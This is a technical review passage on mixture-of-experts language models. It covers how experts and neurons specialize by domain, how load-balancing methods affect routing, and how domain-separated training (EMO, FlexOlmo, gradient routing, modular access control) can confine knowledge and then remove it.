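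For each group, Zhou and colleagues selected the most important 6.25% of the neurons in every layer. They did this separately for two halves of the text so they could compare the overlap within a group with the overlap between groups. Two random selections would share 6.25% of their neurons. The real selections shared 58% to 74% within a group and 15% to 24% between groups.

The selected neurons came from many experts but were concentrated in some of them. To find out whether different domains favor different experts, the researchers kept only the neurons that they had selected for a single group, which were 28% to 40% of each selection. For each expert, they then calculated

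F = (the group's share of the expert's exclusive neurons) / (the group's share of all exclusive neurons in the layer)

This is the same ratio as lift, except that it counts neurons instead of inputs. If mathematics accounts for 10% of a layer's exclusive neurons but 30% of those in one expert, F is 3. The researchers called an expert enriched for a group if F was above 1 and the excess was unlikely to be due to chance.

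| Model | Overlap within a group | Overlap between groups | Share of experts enriched for a group | Share of the group's exclusive neurons in those experts | Extra routing from the group (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 16% | 83% | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 20% | 14% | 83% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66% | 19% | 13% | 83% | 20.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 18% | 83% | 19.6 |
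| Qwen1.5-MoE | 58% | 15% | 23% | 66% | 3.7 |
| OLMoE | 74% | 24% | 17% | 72% | 13.5 |

The last column is the share of the group's routing that goes to its enriched experts, minus the share of other groups' routing that goes to the same experts. The researchers measured it on the half of the text they had not used to find those experts, so it is independent evidence that the experts favor the domain. The column before it is less independent, because an expert counts as enriched only if it has a disproportionate number of the group's exclusive neurons.

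In Qwen1.5-MoE, the extra routing is only 3.7 points, but the neuron selections overlap nearly four times as much within groups as between them. Someone who studied only the routing might conclude that this model barely divides text by domain.

Part of the overlap within a group could arise because both halves of its text use the same experts. To check this, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap that would result from picking the same number of neurons in each expert at random. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this gives 38%. The actual overlap is 66%, so the two halves agree on the neurons within each expert as well as on the experts.

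Another comparison tests whether an expert uses the same neurons for every domain. If it did, and one group selected 50 of the expert's neurons and another selected 30, all 30 would be among the 50. If this were true of every expert, the overlap between groups would be 29% to 49%, but it is actually 15% to 24%. Much of the division by domain therefore takes place inside experts that several domains share. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a typical expert performs the same operation wherever it runs.

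The division depends on context as well as vocabulary. Depending on the model, 6 to 11 tokens occurred in every group of text. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis on these tokens alone, the overlap between groups rose to 29–48%, so common words account for some of the shared neurons. But the overlap within groups also rose, and the gap between the two was still 74–91% as large as before. The same common word activates different neurons in medical text and in code, just as "apple" goes to different experts in different contexts.

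How often an expert runs also explains part of the result. The importance score adds up contributions over all tokens, so a neuron scores higher if its expert runs often. Correcting for this reduced the gap between within-group and between-group overlap from 43–51 points to 27–40. It also reduced the extra routing to enriched experts to 1.9–15.4 points. A substantial division remains, but the uncorrected figures overstate how selective the neurons are on each token they process.

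Format also matters a great deal. Averaged over several selection sizes, multiple-choice questions and ordinary text on the same subject shared only 35% of their neurons, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples with the same format and subject. So some of the neurons that look medical in a test built from exam questions may be used for exam questions in general. But format doesn't explain everything, because the domains remained distinct even among texts with the same format.

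The importance score measures only the size of a neuron's contribution, which another neuron may cancel, as in the offset network for |x|.

### Stable experts with changing neurons

Zhou and colleagues also compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They ranked the neurons in each layer by importance, ranked the experts by the total importance of their neurons, and measured the correlation between the rankings at successive checkpoints. A correlation of 1 means the order did not change. The table gives the median correlation for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

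| Model | Experts | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.990 | 0.939 |
| OpenMoE | 0.916 | 0.842 |

The changes between checkpoints add up. The correlation between the neuron rankings at the first and last checkpoints of pre-training was only 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE.

An expert's total would be more stable than its neurons even if the neurons' changes were random, because increases and decreases would partly cancel. Two results suggest that the changes are more than noise. The researchers selected steps in which the neuron ranking changed noticeably while no more than 5% of the routing moved between experts. On separate text, 209 of 240 such steps in OLMoE and 22 of 27 in OpenMoE met both conditions again. In OLMoE, the neurons with the largest changes changed in the same direction on both sets of text 89% of the time.

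Even so, some division by domain appeared early. After 20 billion tokens of training, the sets of neurons selected for each domain already overlapped far more within a domain than between domains. An expert may therefore keep its rank for medicine while the neurons it uses for medicine change, and an auditor who had mapped only the model's experts would see little sign of the change.

The rankings changed much less in post-training, when developers teach a base model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. The median correlation was above 0.99 for both neurons and experts in OLMoE and in Instella, another open model. Most of the remaining change occurred in the first step, when the models learned from example answers. The median correlation for Instella's neurons in that step was 0.85. A map of a base model's neurons might therefore need checking after this step, but later steps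 would probably change it less.

### How far the accounts conflict

Herbst and colleagues choose examples by the size of an expert's output, while Lasy and colleagues choose features by their effect on routing. These methods can give different descriptions of the same expert. For example, an expert might process 100,000 tokens. Its output has a length of 10 on 1,000 of them, all in LaTeX formulas, and a length of 2 on the other 99,000, which cover many topics. The snippets with the largest outputs would all contain LaTeX, so we would label it a LaTeX expert using the first method. The features that best predict its routing would come mostly from the other topics, which would also account for 95% of the total length of its outputs.

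Lasy and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind when they used labels from the other group's method to predict routing. The labels for 19% of OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored zero. The labels therefore predict poorly which tokens an expert receives, but they could still be right about where its output is largest.

The two studies also group inputs differently. An expert that closes brackets might respond to subscripts in physics, matrices in statistics and formulas in economics. Clustering features by topic could count these as three unrelated things, although the expert performs the same operation on all of them. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs that have similar content or that need similar processing. Similar processing could reconcile the two accounts, but nobody has yet identified an operation that bruises and diodes both need. The bracket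 expert would be a good test case because it is in the OLMoE layer where each expert's features fell into 10.8 clusters on average.

The studies conflict over whether an expert can serve as a single interpretable unit. Herbst and colleagues argue that it can, partly because the router sends it only a family of related tokens. The other three studies give reasons to doubt this. A linear router can give unrelated hidden states the same scores, the features that predict an expert's routing cover many topics, and an expert's most important neurons change from one domain to another. An expert's label may still be useful for finding its strongest effects, but it is not a safe guide to everything that removing the expert would change.

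The findings of Lasy and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues are easier to reconcile. An expert can have many unrelated features and still have more medical features than other experts do. This would explain why the features fall into fewer clusters than expected by chance, and how a model can route medical text differently without having a purely medical expert.

The cluster counts come only from OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, where the average expert handles an eighth of all tokens. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B runs 8 of 256 experts, so its average expert handles one token in 32. Experts there could be narrower, but Zhou and colleagues' results show no clear trend. GLM-4.7-Flash runs 4 of 64 experts, so its average expert handles twice as large a share of the tokens as Qwen's, yet in both models the enriched experts hold 83% of a domain's exclusive neurons.

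## How routers and experts specialize during training

At the start of training, the experts in a layer usually differ only in their random starting weights, so the router has little basis for sending medical text to one expert rather than another. Eigen and colleagues described how small differences grow. An expert that happens to do slightly better on the first few examples gets a higher gating weight. Training then changes that expert more than the others, so it improves faster and its gating weight rises again.

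This feedback loop can produce a useful division or leave most experts idle, depending on which expert leads on which inputs. Suppose a layer has two experts, and its inputs come from two equally common clusters, A and B, that the router can tell apart. Let p be expert 1's share of the gating weight on cluster A, and let e₁ and e₂ be the two experts' errors there. Each training update has two effects:

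1. Each expert's error falls in proportion to its share. A share of 50% cuts the error by 25%, and a share of 80% cuts it by 40%.
2. The gap between the router's scores for the two experts grows by 20p(1 − p)(e₂ − e₁). This is the result of gradient descent on the average error, pe₁ + (1 − p)e₂, with a step size of 10.

If expert 1 starts with a slightly smaller error, its share grows quickly:

| Updates | Expert 1's share of cluster A | Expert 1's error | Expert 2's error |
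|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 89% | 0.18 | 0.47 |

If expert 2 starts with the same small lead on cluster B, it takes over that cluster in the same way, and each expert ends up with one cluster. But if expert 1 leads on both clusters, the table applies to both, and expert 1 soon handles 89% of all inputs. The example ignores that learning about one cluster could help or hurt an expert on the other.

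*Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) reports a severe case of this collapse in a language model with 512 experts per layer, of which 26 run on each token. When the only safeguard was a penalty on large router scores, the routing became as concentrated as it would be with 28 equally used experts. Nearly every token must therefore have gone to nearly the same 26 experts. The model still predicted text about as well as a dense one, so its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

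### Keeping every expert in use

Eigen and colleagues prevented collapse by capping the experts' running totals. If an expert's total exceeded the average by more than a fixed margin, they set its gating weight to zero for the next input. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) instead added a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the square of the coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of the experts' loads.

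Most recent models use a different penalty, the load-balancing loss. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, write it as

L = N Σ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. When one expert runs on each token, L is 1 if all the experts have equal shares and N if a single expert has everything. Developers multiply L by a small weight, such as 0.008, and add it to the prediction loss. Because fᵢ is a count, the gradient acts through Pᵢ. It pushes down the probabilities of the busiest experts most.

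In the two-expert example, suppose that f and P both equal the experts' shares after four updates. If expert 1 leads on both clusters, the shares are 0.89 and 0.11, and L is about 1.62. If each expert leads on a different cluster, both shares are 0.5, and L is 1. The loss therefore penalizes the collapse but not the useful division, provided the batch contains inputs from both clusters. On a batch from cluster A alone, L would be about 1.62 in either case.

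The main alternative adds a bias to each expert's score. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, describe the version from DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model:

1. Add the bias bᵢ to expert i's score, and select the k experts with the highest totals.
2. Calculate the selected experts' weights from their original scores, without the biases.
3. After each training step, lower the biases of overloaded experts and raise those of underloaded ones.

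If two experts score 2.0 and 1.9 for a token, adding a bias of −0.2 to the first score sends the token to the second expert. The bias doesn't add a balancing term to the gradient, but it still changes which tokens each expert learns from, so it can also make it harder for experts to specialize by domain.

### Balancing over one topic or many

Large models train on many processors at once, each of which handles a small part of the batch, called a micro-batch. Qiu and colleagues point out that most open training software calculates the load-balancing loss separately for each micro-batch and then averages the results. A micro-batch may contain only a few sequences, often from a single source. If they are all code, the loss pushes the router to spread code evenly over all the experts. If the next micro-batch is all mathematics, the loss does the same for mathematics, so experts have little room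 to specialize in either.

Qiu and colleagues fixed this with a small change to the formula. Let fᵢⱼ and Pᵢⱼ be the values for expert i in micro-batch j. The usual loss is the average over j of N Σ fᵢⱼPᵢⱼ. They replaced fᵢⱼ with its average over all the micro-batches, so that only the whole batch has to be balanced. The processors exchange just one number per expert. If there are too few processors to handle the whole batch together, they can add up the counts over several rounds.

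The researchers compared the two versions in models of three sizes:

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | MMLU score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 | 41.6% | 8.167 |
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 32 | 42.1% | 8.062 |
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 512 | 43.5% | 8.038 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 | 60.0% | 5.778 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 512 | 60.8% | 5.603 |
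| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 | 55.0% | 5.862 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 128 | 57.3% | 5.779 |

Routing also became more specialized when balancing was applied over the whole batch instead of within each micro-batch. With micro-batch balancing, no expert ran on more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics, and experts ran about equally often on literature. With whole-batch balancing, many experts ran on more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. Three kinds of Chinese text shared many of their busiest experts, while code had almost entirely different ones. These are routing counts, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the specialization more rigorously.

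A larger batch contains more varied text and gives a less noisy estimate of each expert's load, and either could explain the improvement. To separate the two, the researchers calculated the loads from a micro-batch-sized random sample of tokens from the whole batch. Perplexity in the smallest model was 8.041, compared with 8.038 using the whole batch and 8.167 using an ordinary micro-batch. The variety of the text therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Cutting the weight of the micro-batch loss from 0.008 to 0.001 only lowered perplexity to 8.159.

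Developers have a practical reason to balance expert load within small batches. When the experts on one processor receive more tokens than the rest, the other processors have to wait. In the 43-billion-parameter model, balancing across 128 sequences made each training step 5.8% slower. Adding back a micro-batch loss at 1% of the main loss's weight reduced the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

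### How balancing hides what tokens share

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a possible explanation for the effect of small batches. In their Proposition 2, each token's hidden state is h = μ + ξ. The vector μ is the same for every token in the batch, and ξ is what distinguishes the token, with an average of zero over the batch. They use a simplified balancing loss, the squared distance between the router's average probabilities and an even split. The argument has three steps:

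1. If R is the router's weight matrix, the token's scores are z = Rμ + Rξ. When the scores are small, the probability of each of the E experts is close to 1/E + (zᵢ − z̄)/E, where z̄ is the average score.
2. Averaging over the batch removes ξ, so any imbalance that remains comes from μ.
3. The loss is therefore close to zero only if μ adds the same amount to every expert's score. In that case, μ has no influence on which experts run.

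Suppose there are three experts, and μ adds 0.3 to the first one's score and nothing to the others'. The average probabilities are then about 40%, 30% and 30%. Balancing pushes the router toward having μ add the same amount to all three scores.

In a micro-batch of code, the features that mark the text as code are part of μ, so balancing trains the router to ignore them. In a mixed batch, those features are part of ξ and can still influence routing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also suggest that μ changes between small batches, which makes it harder for the router to learn informative directions. They did not train models to test this explanation, but it is consistent with the random-sample experiment, in which the sampled tokens had less in common than those in a micro-batch.

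The proposition leaves out the prediction loss, so real routers should weaken the shared direction without ignoring it completely. There are signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, whose developers used a load-balancing loss. Its hidden states grow more alike in deeper layers, but after layer 11 the router's outputs do not become much more alike, because the router responds less to the direction that the tokens share. Trinity Mini and Moonlight, whose developers didn't use that loss, don't show this pattern, but they were also trained with a different optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In Trinity Mini, the hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so the router had less to suppress. The comparison is consistent with the proposition but doesn't isolate the effect of the load-balancing loss.

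### Purity against even use

Nobody knows which routing would be best for ordinary training text, so Falke and colleagues built a testbed in which a good division is known in advance. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages that use different scripts: German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. The models had a single layer with 32 experts, four of which ran on each token, so each language could have four experts of its own.

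Some tokens, such as digits and punctuation, occur in every language, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict the language from a single token. They labeled as language-specific the half of the tokens that it classified correctly with the most confidence. They then built a reference router that sent these tokens only to their language's four experts and learned how to route the rest. It achieved a lower prediction loss than any router that learned all of its routing. Sending every token to its own language's experts gave the worst result.

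The testbed uses two measures:

- Routing purity is each expert's purity for the language it receives most, counting only language-specific tokens and averaged over the experts. With eight equally common languages, it would be about one eighth if every expert received the same mixture.
- Expert utilization is Σ min(fᵢ, 1/E), where fᵢ is expert i's share of the routed tokens and E is the number of experts. For four experts with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it is 25 + 25 + 20 + 10 = 80%.

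Falke and colleagues trained 98 models with different balancing methods and strengths, balancing over 1, 2, 8, 16 or all 64 sequences in a batch. Each sequence contained only one language. When they balanced over one sequence at a time, weaker balancing gave purer but less evenly used experts, and purity fell almost linearly as utilization rose. Balancing over more sequences allowed both purity and utilization to be high. The method mattered much less than the number of sequences. The load-balancing loss, the bias method and two algorithms that assign tokens evenly or almost evenly all worked well over enough sequences.

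Strict limits on how many tokens an expert may take from each micro-batch cancelled these benefits. Such limits are a common shortcut for keeping processors synchronized, and they leave the excess tokens unprocessed by any expert. With strict limits, purity was lower, and the best prediction loss came from strong balancing over few sequences.

Languages with separate scripts are probably among the easiest domains for a router to distinguish, so the same settings might not separate law from medicine. Falke and colleagues also trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on two trillion tokens of ordinary text. Balancing over 64 sequences gave a lower prediction loss than balancing over 16 or 4, especially on mathematics and scientific papers, although utilization was about 96% in every case. They attribute the improvement to specialization, which is plausible, but purity can only be calculated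 when the text's domains are known, and they did not measure it in these models.

### When experts provably find hidden clusters

The two-expert example assumes that the router can already tell the clusters apart. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, prove that a router can learn to do so from an artificial classification task. Each input is a set of vectors in no fixed order:

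- one marks the input's cluster
- one points along the cluster's own label direction, with a sign that gives the correct answer (+1 or −1)
- one is a decoy that points along another cluster's label direction, with a random sign
- the rest are noise

The task is easy within a cluster because only one direction matters, but without information about the cluster, a network can't distinguish the label from the decoy. Chen and colleagues prove that if labels and decoys are equally strong on average, any single expert of the kind they study is wrong at least 12.5% of the time. This limit applies to any network that processes each vector separately and adds up the results, however many neurons it has.

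A mixture with somewhat more experts than clusters can reach almost perfect accuracy. In the proof, training has two stages:

1. *Exploration.* The router's weights start at zero, and random noise in its scores spreads the inputs almost evenly. Each expert's starting weights happen to favor one cluster's label direction slightly. The neurons cube their inputs, which makes this small lead grow until the expert is accurate on that cluster but not on the others.
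2. *Router learning.* Now that the experts differ, the router learns to recognize the cluster marks and sends each input to an expert that handles it well.

The experts therefore begin to specialize before the feedback loop starts, because the router still treats them alike during exploration. The training method analyzed in the proof also prevents collapse without a load-balancing loss. It rescales every expert's updates to the same size, so an expert that receives more inputs does not learn faster.

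In experiments with four clusters and eight experts, the mixture reached 99.5% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for a single network with the same number of neurons. A mixture of linear experts reached 93.0% but hardly separated the clusters, although linear experts could in principle have solved the task perfectly. In one run with 100% accuracy, four experts each received exactly one cluster and the other four received nothing, which is a purity of 100% and a utilization of 50% by the testbed's measures.

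Kawata and colleagues, in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, study a harder problem in which the network has to predict a number. For an input x from cluster c, the answer is

y = f_c(w_c · x) + s_c g(w_g · x) + noise

Each cluster c has its own function f_c and direction w_c, while all clusters share g and w_g. The factors s_c add up to zero, so the shared signal cancels out over the whole dataset. With two clusters, for example, g might raise the answer in one and lower it by the same amount in the other.

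For some problems of this form, the paper proves that a network without a router never learns the common direction. Early in training, a neuron responds almost equally to both clusters. One cluster moves the neuron's weights towards w_g and the other moves them away, so the two effects nearly cancel. In a mixture, each expert eventually receives inputs from only one cluster, so this cancellation stops and the expert can learn the common direction.

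This is consistent with the results of Abedsoltan and colleagues, whose ordinary networks developed neurons for separate clusters. Kawata and colleagues also prove that each neuron in the network without a router aligns with at least one cluster's own direction, w_c. Their network specializes to that extent but does not learn the common signal, which was absent from the data Abedsoltan and colleagues used. The negative result applies to an idealized form of gradient descent, so another training method might succeed.

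The positive result also depends on an unusual training procedure. Kawata and colleagues train the experts first and the router second. They then restart the experts from random weights, train them again with the router fixed, and fit their output weights. The first phase must be long enough for the experts to become different from each other, because the router can't learn until they do. In language models, the experts and the router train together from the first step.

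### How early routing settles

Much of the routing settles early. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, passed the same 16,384 tokens of web text through checkpoints of small language models with 64 experts per layer. They measured how often a token's top-ranked expert was the same as 200 training steps earlier. The agreement was no better than chance at step 200, about 60% at step 400 (a tenth of the way through training) and more than 95% at the end. Still, if 5% of tokens independently changed their top expert in each 200-step interval, only about 60% would keep the same expert throughout ten intervals.

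Routing in larger models also appears to settle early. According to *Ban&Pick* (2025), OLMoE's developers found that about 60% of routing decisions had settled after 1% of pre-training, and OpenMoE's developers found that about 80% had settled after 40%. *Ban&Pick* argues that routers therefore become fixed before the experts have matured. In the testbed, purity and utilization stabilized after 25% to 30% of training.

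Experts adapt to the router during this early period. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) measured how well a router's score for an expert predicts the strength of the signals inside that expert. In OLMoE, the correlation peaked at about 20,000 steps, less than 2% of the way through training, then declined but stayed positive. It also rose and then declined in a model trained without a load-balancing loss, so load balancing is not needed for this pattern.

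Once routing is stable, each expert keeps learning from much the same kinds of tokens, though the expert itself still changes, as the shifting neuron rankings in OLMoE show. When training data repeat, the expert sees the same examples many times. Jha and colleagues found that in models with 128 experts, removing one expert did 2.3 times as much damage after training on data repeated 32 times as after training on data without repeats. In models with 16 experts, it did 1.1 times as much. This shows that the experts became harder to replace, but not that they divided the text by topic.

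Specialization can also weaken later in training. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) measured how much a token's category reveals about its routing in a small bilingual model. The link formed early and stayed stable for several passes through the data. After the eighth pass, it weakened in every MoE layer, while the model spread its tokens more evenly over the experts.

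Qiu and colleagues tested how much early routing matters by changing the number of sequences they balanced together partway through 100,000 training steps:

| Sequences balanced together | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 from step 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 from step 30,000 | 7.297 |
| 2, then 512 from step 10,000 | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 from step 50,000 | 7.373 |

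Switching to balancing over 512 sequences after a tenth of training recovered just over half of the possible improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to routing that had already become fixed. However, the last row shows that settled routing can still change. Going back to balancing two sequences at a time, halfway through training, removed about 95% of the advantage the model would otherwise have had.

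## Training experts to divide by domain on purpose

Balancing the load over many documents lets a router send code to some experts and literature to others, but doesn't require it to. Developers can build this division into training, much as they can add losses to spread attention heads over an image. They then have to decide what counts as a domain. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) uses document boundaries in place of domain labels. Other researchers label the training data by domain, then either train each expert separately or control which parameters each domain can change.

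### One pool of experts for each document

Most documents stay within one domain. If all the tokens in a document have to share a limited set of experts, similar documents should come to use similar sets. EMO, a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts per layer, applies this idea during training as follows:

1. The router gives every token in a document a probability for each expert, as usual.
2. The layer averages these probabilities over the document. The d experts with the highest averages form the document's pool.
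3. For each token, the layer sets the probabilities of experts outside the pool to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1.
4. Each token runs the k experts in the pool with the highest probabilities.
5. Training updates the experts and the router to reduce the usual prediction and load-balancing losses.

Suppose a layer has four experts, d is 2 and k is 1. A document has two tokens. The first has probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second has 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. The averages are 0.35, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.25, so experts 1 and 2 form the pool. The second token would have gone to expert 4. It now goes to expert 2, whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6, so expert 2 learns from this token instead of expert 4.

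Load balancing within each micro-batch conflicts with this rule, because it pushes a document's tokens to spread over all the experts, while the rule limits them to a small pool. Training was unstable when Wang, Bhagia and Min combined the two, so they switched to the whole-batch balancing that Qiu and colleagues had developed. This lets each document use a small pool, as long as different documents use different pools.

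The pool size, d, determines how strict the division is. If d equals k, every token in a document runs the same experts, and if d includes all the experts, the model is a standard MoE. Any fixed size has a drawback. In a short training run with d fixed at 32, the model answered 36.6% of MMLU questions correctly when it kept 32 experts per layer, but only 33.6% with all 128. The researchers therefore drew d at random for each document, from 8 up to the full number of experts, which raised the scores to 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128.

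### What EMO gains and loses

Wang, Bhagia and Min trained EMO and a standard MoE model of the same design on the same trillion tokens. Each has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them per token.

| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests (average) | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers (average) | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
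| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

They describe the two models as matching, but EMO scores up to 1.9 points lower on every row except MMLU.

EMO's expert groups correspond to subjects and genres. The researchers recorded the routing of the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents, grouped tokens with similar routing into 32 clusters, and had an AI tool label the clusters. EMO's labels included health, US politics, news reporting, and film and book reviews, while the standard model's included prepositions, proper names and definite articles. News reporting and reviews are genres as much as subjects, and nothing about document boundaries trains the model to separate subject from genre.

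Routing also differed more between domains in EMO than in the standard model when the researchers compared 24 human-labeled domains. They averaged the routing over each domain's documents, then measured how similar the averages were on a scale where 1 means the same relative use of every expert. Most pairs of domains scored above 0.6 in the standard model but below 0.4 in EMO. Early layers showed little division by domain in either model.

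The main test was whether a few experts are enough for one domain. For each of 16 MMLU domains, such as physics or law, Wang, Bhagia and Min ranked the experts in each layer by their average probability on sample questions and kept only the top ones. The table also includes a model that trained as a standard MoE for a trillion tokens and followed the pool rule only for the last 50 billion.

| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU | Pool rule only at the end, MMLU |
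|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

The standard model lost about 10 points with 32 experts and 15 with 16. On MMLU, a 15-point loss would leave it barely better than guessing (25%). EMO lost 2.9 points with 16 experts, which is much less but still about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. The choice of experts matters, because accuracy fell quickly towards guessing when the researchers kept random ones. The last column suggests that late training can partly change a router's established patterns.

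A small set of experts has more trouble with text that fits no particular domain. MMLU has a catch-all category called "other", which the researchers left out of their averages. In versions trained on 130 billion tokens, EMO with 32 or 8 experts did worse on this category than models of the same size trained from scratch, though it matched or beat them on the specific domains.

### Experts trained separately on labeled data

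In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) divide experts by who owns the training data. Their method is for organizations that want to contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each owner takes the same public model, copies its feed-forward networks to make a new expert, and trains that expert alongside the original networks, keeping those and the attention layers frozen. The owner also trains one row of the router, rᵢ, which starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents. To combine the experts, the developers stack these rows, and they can improve the result by tuning the router on public data.

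A token with hidden state x prefers expert i to the public expert only if

rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x

where r_pub is the public expert's row and bᵢ is a negative constant. Text that resembles none of the owners' data therefore goes to the public expert by default. Text that resembles several owners' data can use several experts, because the final model runs four of its eight on each token and can choose different ones in each layer.

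The combined model, with a public expert and experts for mathematics, code and educational text, averaged 47.8, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A standard MoE model trained on all the data together averaged 51.5 but used about twice as much computation. When it was trained with the same computation as the combined model, on half the data, it averaged 46.3. Keeping the data separate thus lowered the average score by 3.7 points when both models saw all of it.

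Freezing the shared layers works less well in post-training. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a finished 7-billion-parameter chat model. With the shared layers frozen, the tool-use expert could not learn the special tokens it needed and scored 20.3, compared with 46.4 when the input and output layers were unfrozen. They therefore unfroze more of the shared layers at each stage of training and averaged the experts' versions of these layers when merging. They also had to mix general data into each expert's training. Without it, the mathematics expert's overall score was 25.8 instead of 36.8.

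The merged model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for a single model retrained on everything. It fell furthest behind in code, where it scored 49.9 versus 59.6. But developers can update the merged model one domain at a time. Replacing an older code expert raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed the score in every other category by less than 2 points.

These experts differ in their training data, but the best version of the merged model runs all five (the four new ones and the original) on every token. When Morrison and colleagues limited it to three experts per token, the mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 19.5, below the original model's 23.6. The mathematics expert was still in the model, so the router probably often left it out. *DivMoE* (2026) makes each token use experts from more than one domain, because a coding prompt can contain ordinary language, algorithmic reasoning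 and syntax. It splits each domain specialist into several smaller experts and lets a token use at most one from each domain. EMO instead restricts a whole document to one pool of experts.

### Steering knowledge into chosen parameters

Training changes parameters by following gradients, so blocking a parameter's gradient on a piece of text prevents that text from changing the parameter. *Gradient Routing* (2024) used this to confine certain knowledge to a known part of a 28-million-parameter transformer, then removed that part. Performance on other text fell in proportion to the amount of data whose gradients were blocked this way.

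Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and tested it on a 254-million-parameter model of Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology, then trained the model by these rules:

| Text | Reserved parameters | All other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | Run and learn | Run but do not learn |
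| Labeled as another topic | Switched off | Run and learn |
| Unlabeled | Run and learn | Run and learn |

Wikipedia's topic classifier determined which articles counted as biology. The researchers treated 90% of the non-biology articles as unlabeled, so training on an article about medicine, for example, could store biological knowledge anywhere in the network. But unlabeled text still tends to change the appropriate parameters, because once the reserved parameters have specialized, similar text changes them more.

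Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with some parameters reserved for Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they removed the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included only 965,000 Spanish tokens. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same performance on general text.

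*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module to a dense model for each restricted domain: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Labels on the training data determine which module runs, so there is no learned router. After training, the developer chooses which modules to leave on. Virology text always updates the virology module and updates the shared core about half the time. Updating the core more often improves the model's knowledge of virology but makes that knowledge harder to remove.

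Roland and colleagues measure what remains after removal with the compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same prediction loss. When half the training data had no labels, the ratio for removed domains was 0.60. Data filtering, which left out only the labeled text from those domains, gave 0.85 because the model still learned from the unlabeled text. With complete labels, the modular models stayed close to data filtering at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

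### Whether a skill disappears with its experts

Even a model that has never seen a domain can predict some of its text, so a fair test of removing a module is whether the model then resembles one trained without that domain. In an experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues removed the module for stories about deadlines, and the compute ratio for those stories was 0.61. A model trained without any such stories scored 0.65. Most of the remaining ability must therefore come from general knowledge of language and stories.

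The biology experiment comes close to passing this test. Shilov and colleagues retrained their model on biology after the removal, and it needed 92 million biology tokens to catch up with an ordinary model. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed the same number. A model treated with a conventional unlearning method, which alters a finished model, needed only 13 million.

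Removing an expert from FlexOlmo should remove nearly everything the model learned from that owner's data, since training on the data changed only that expert and its row of the router. The model can still keep some of the skill. The public model scored 76.0 on writing news, although its training data excluded news articles, and the full model with a news expert scored 80.7. In mathematics, the scores were 8.2 and 48.5. Removing one of the experts that Morrison and colleagues trained gives a weaker guarantee that the data's influence is gone, because the averaged shared layers contain changes from several experts' training. On safety, the original model scored 51.3, while their merged model scored 74.9 before they added the safety expert and 94.0 afterwards.

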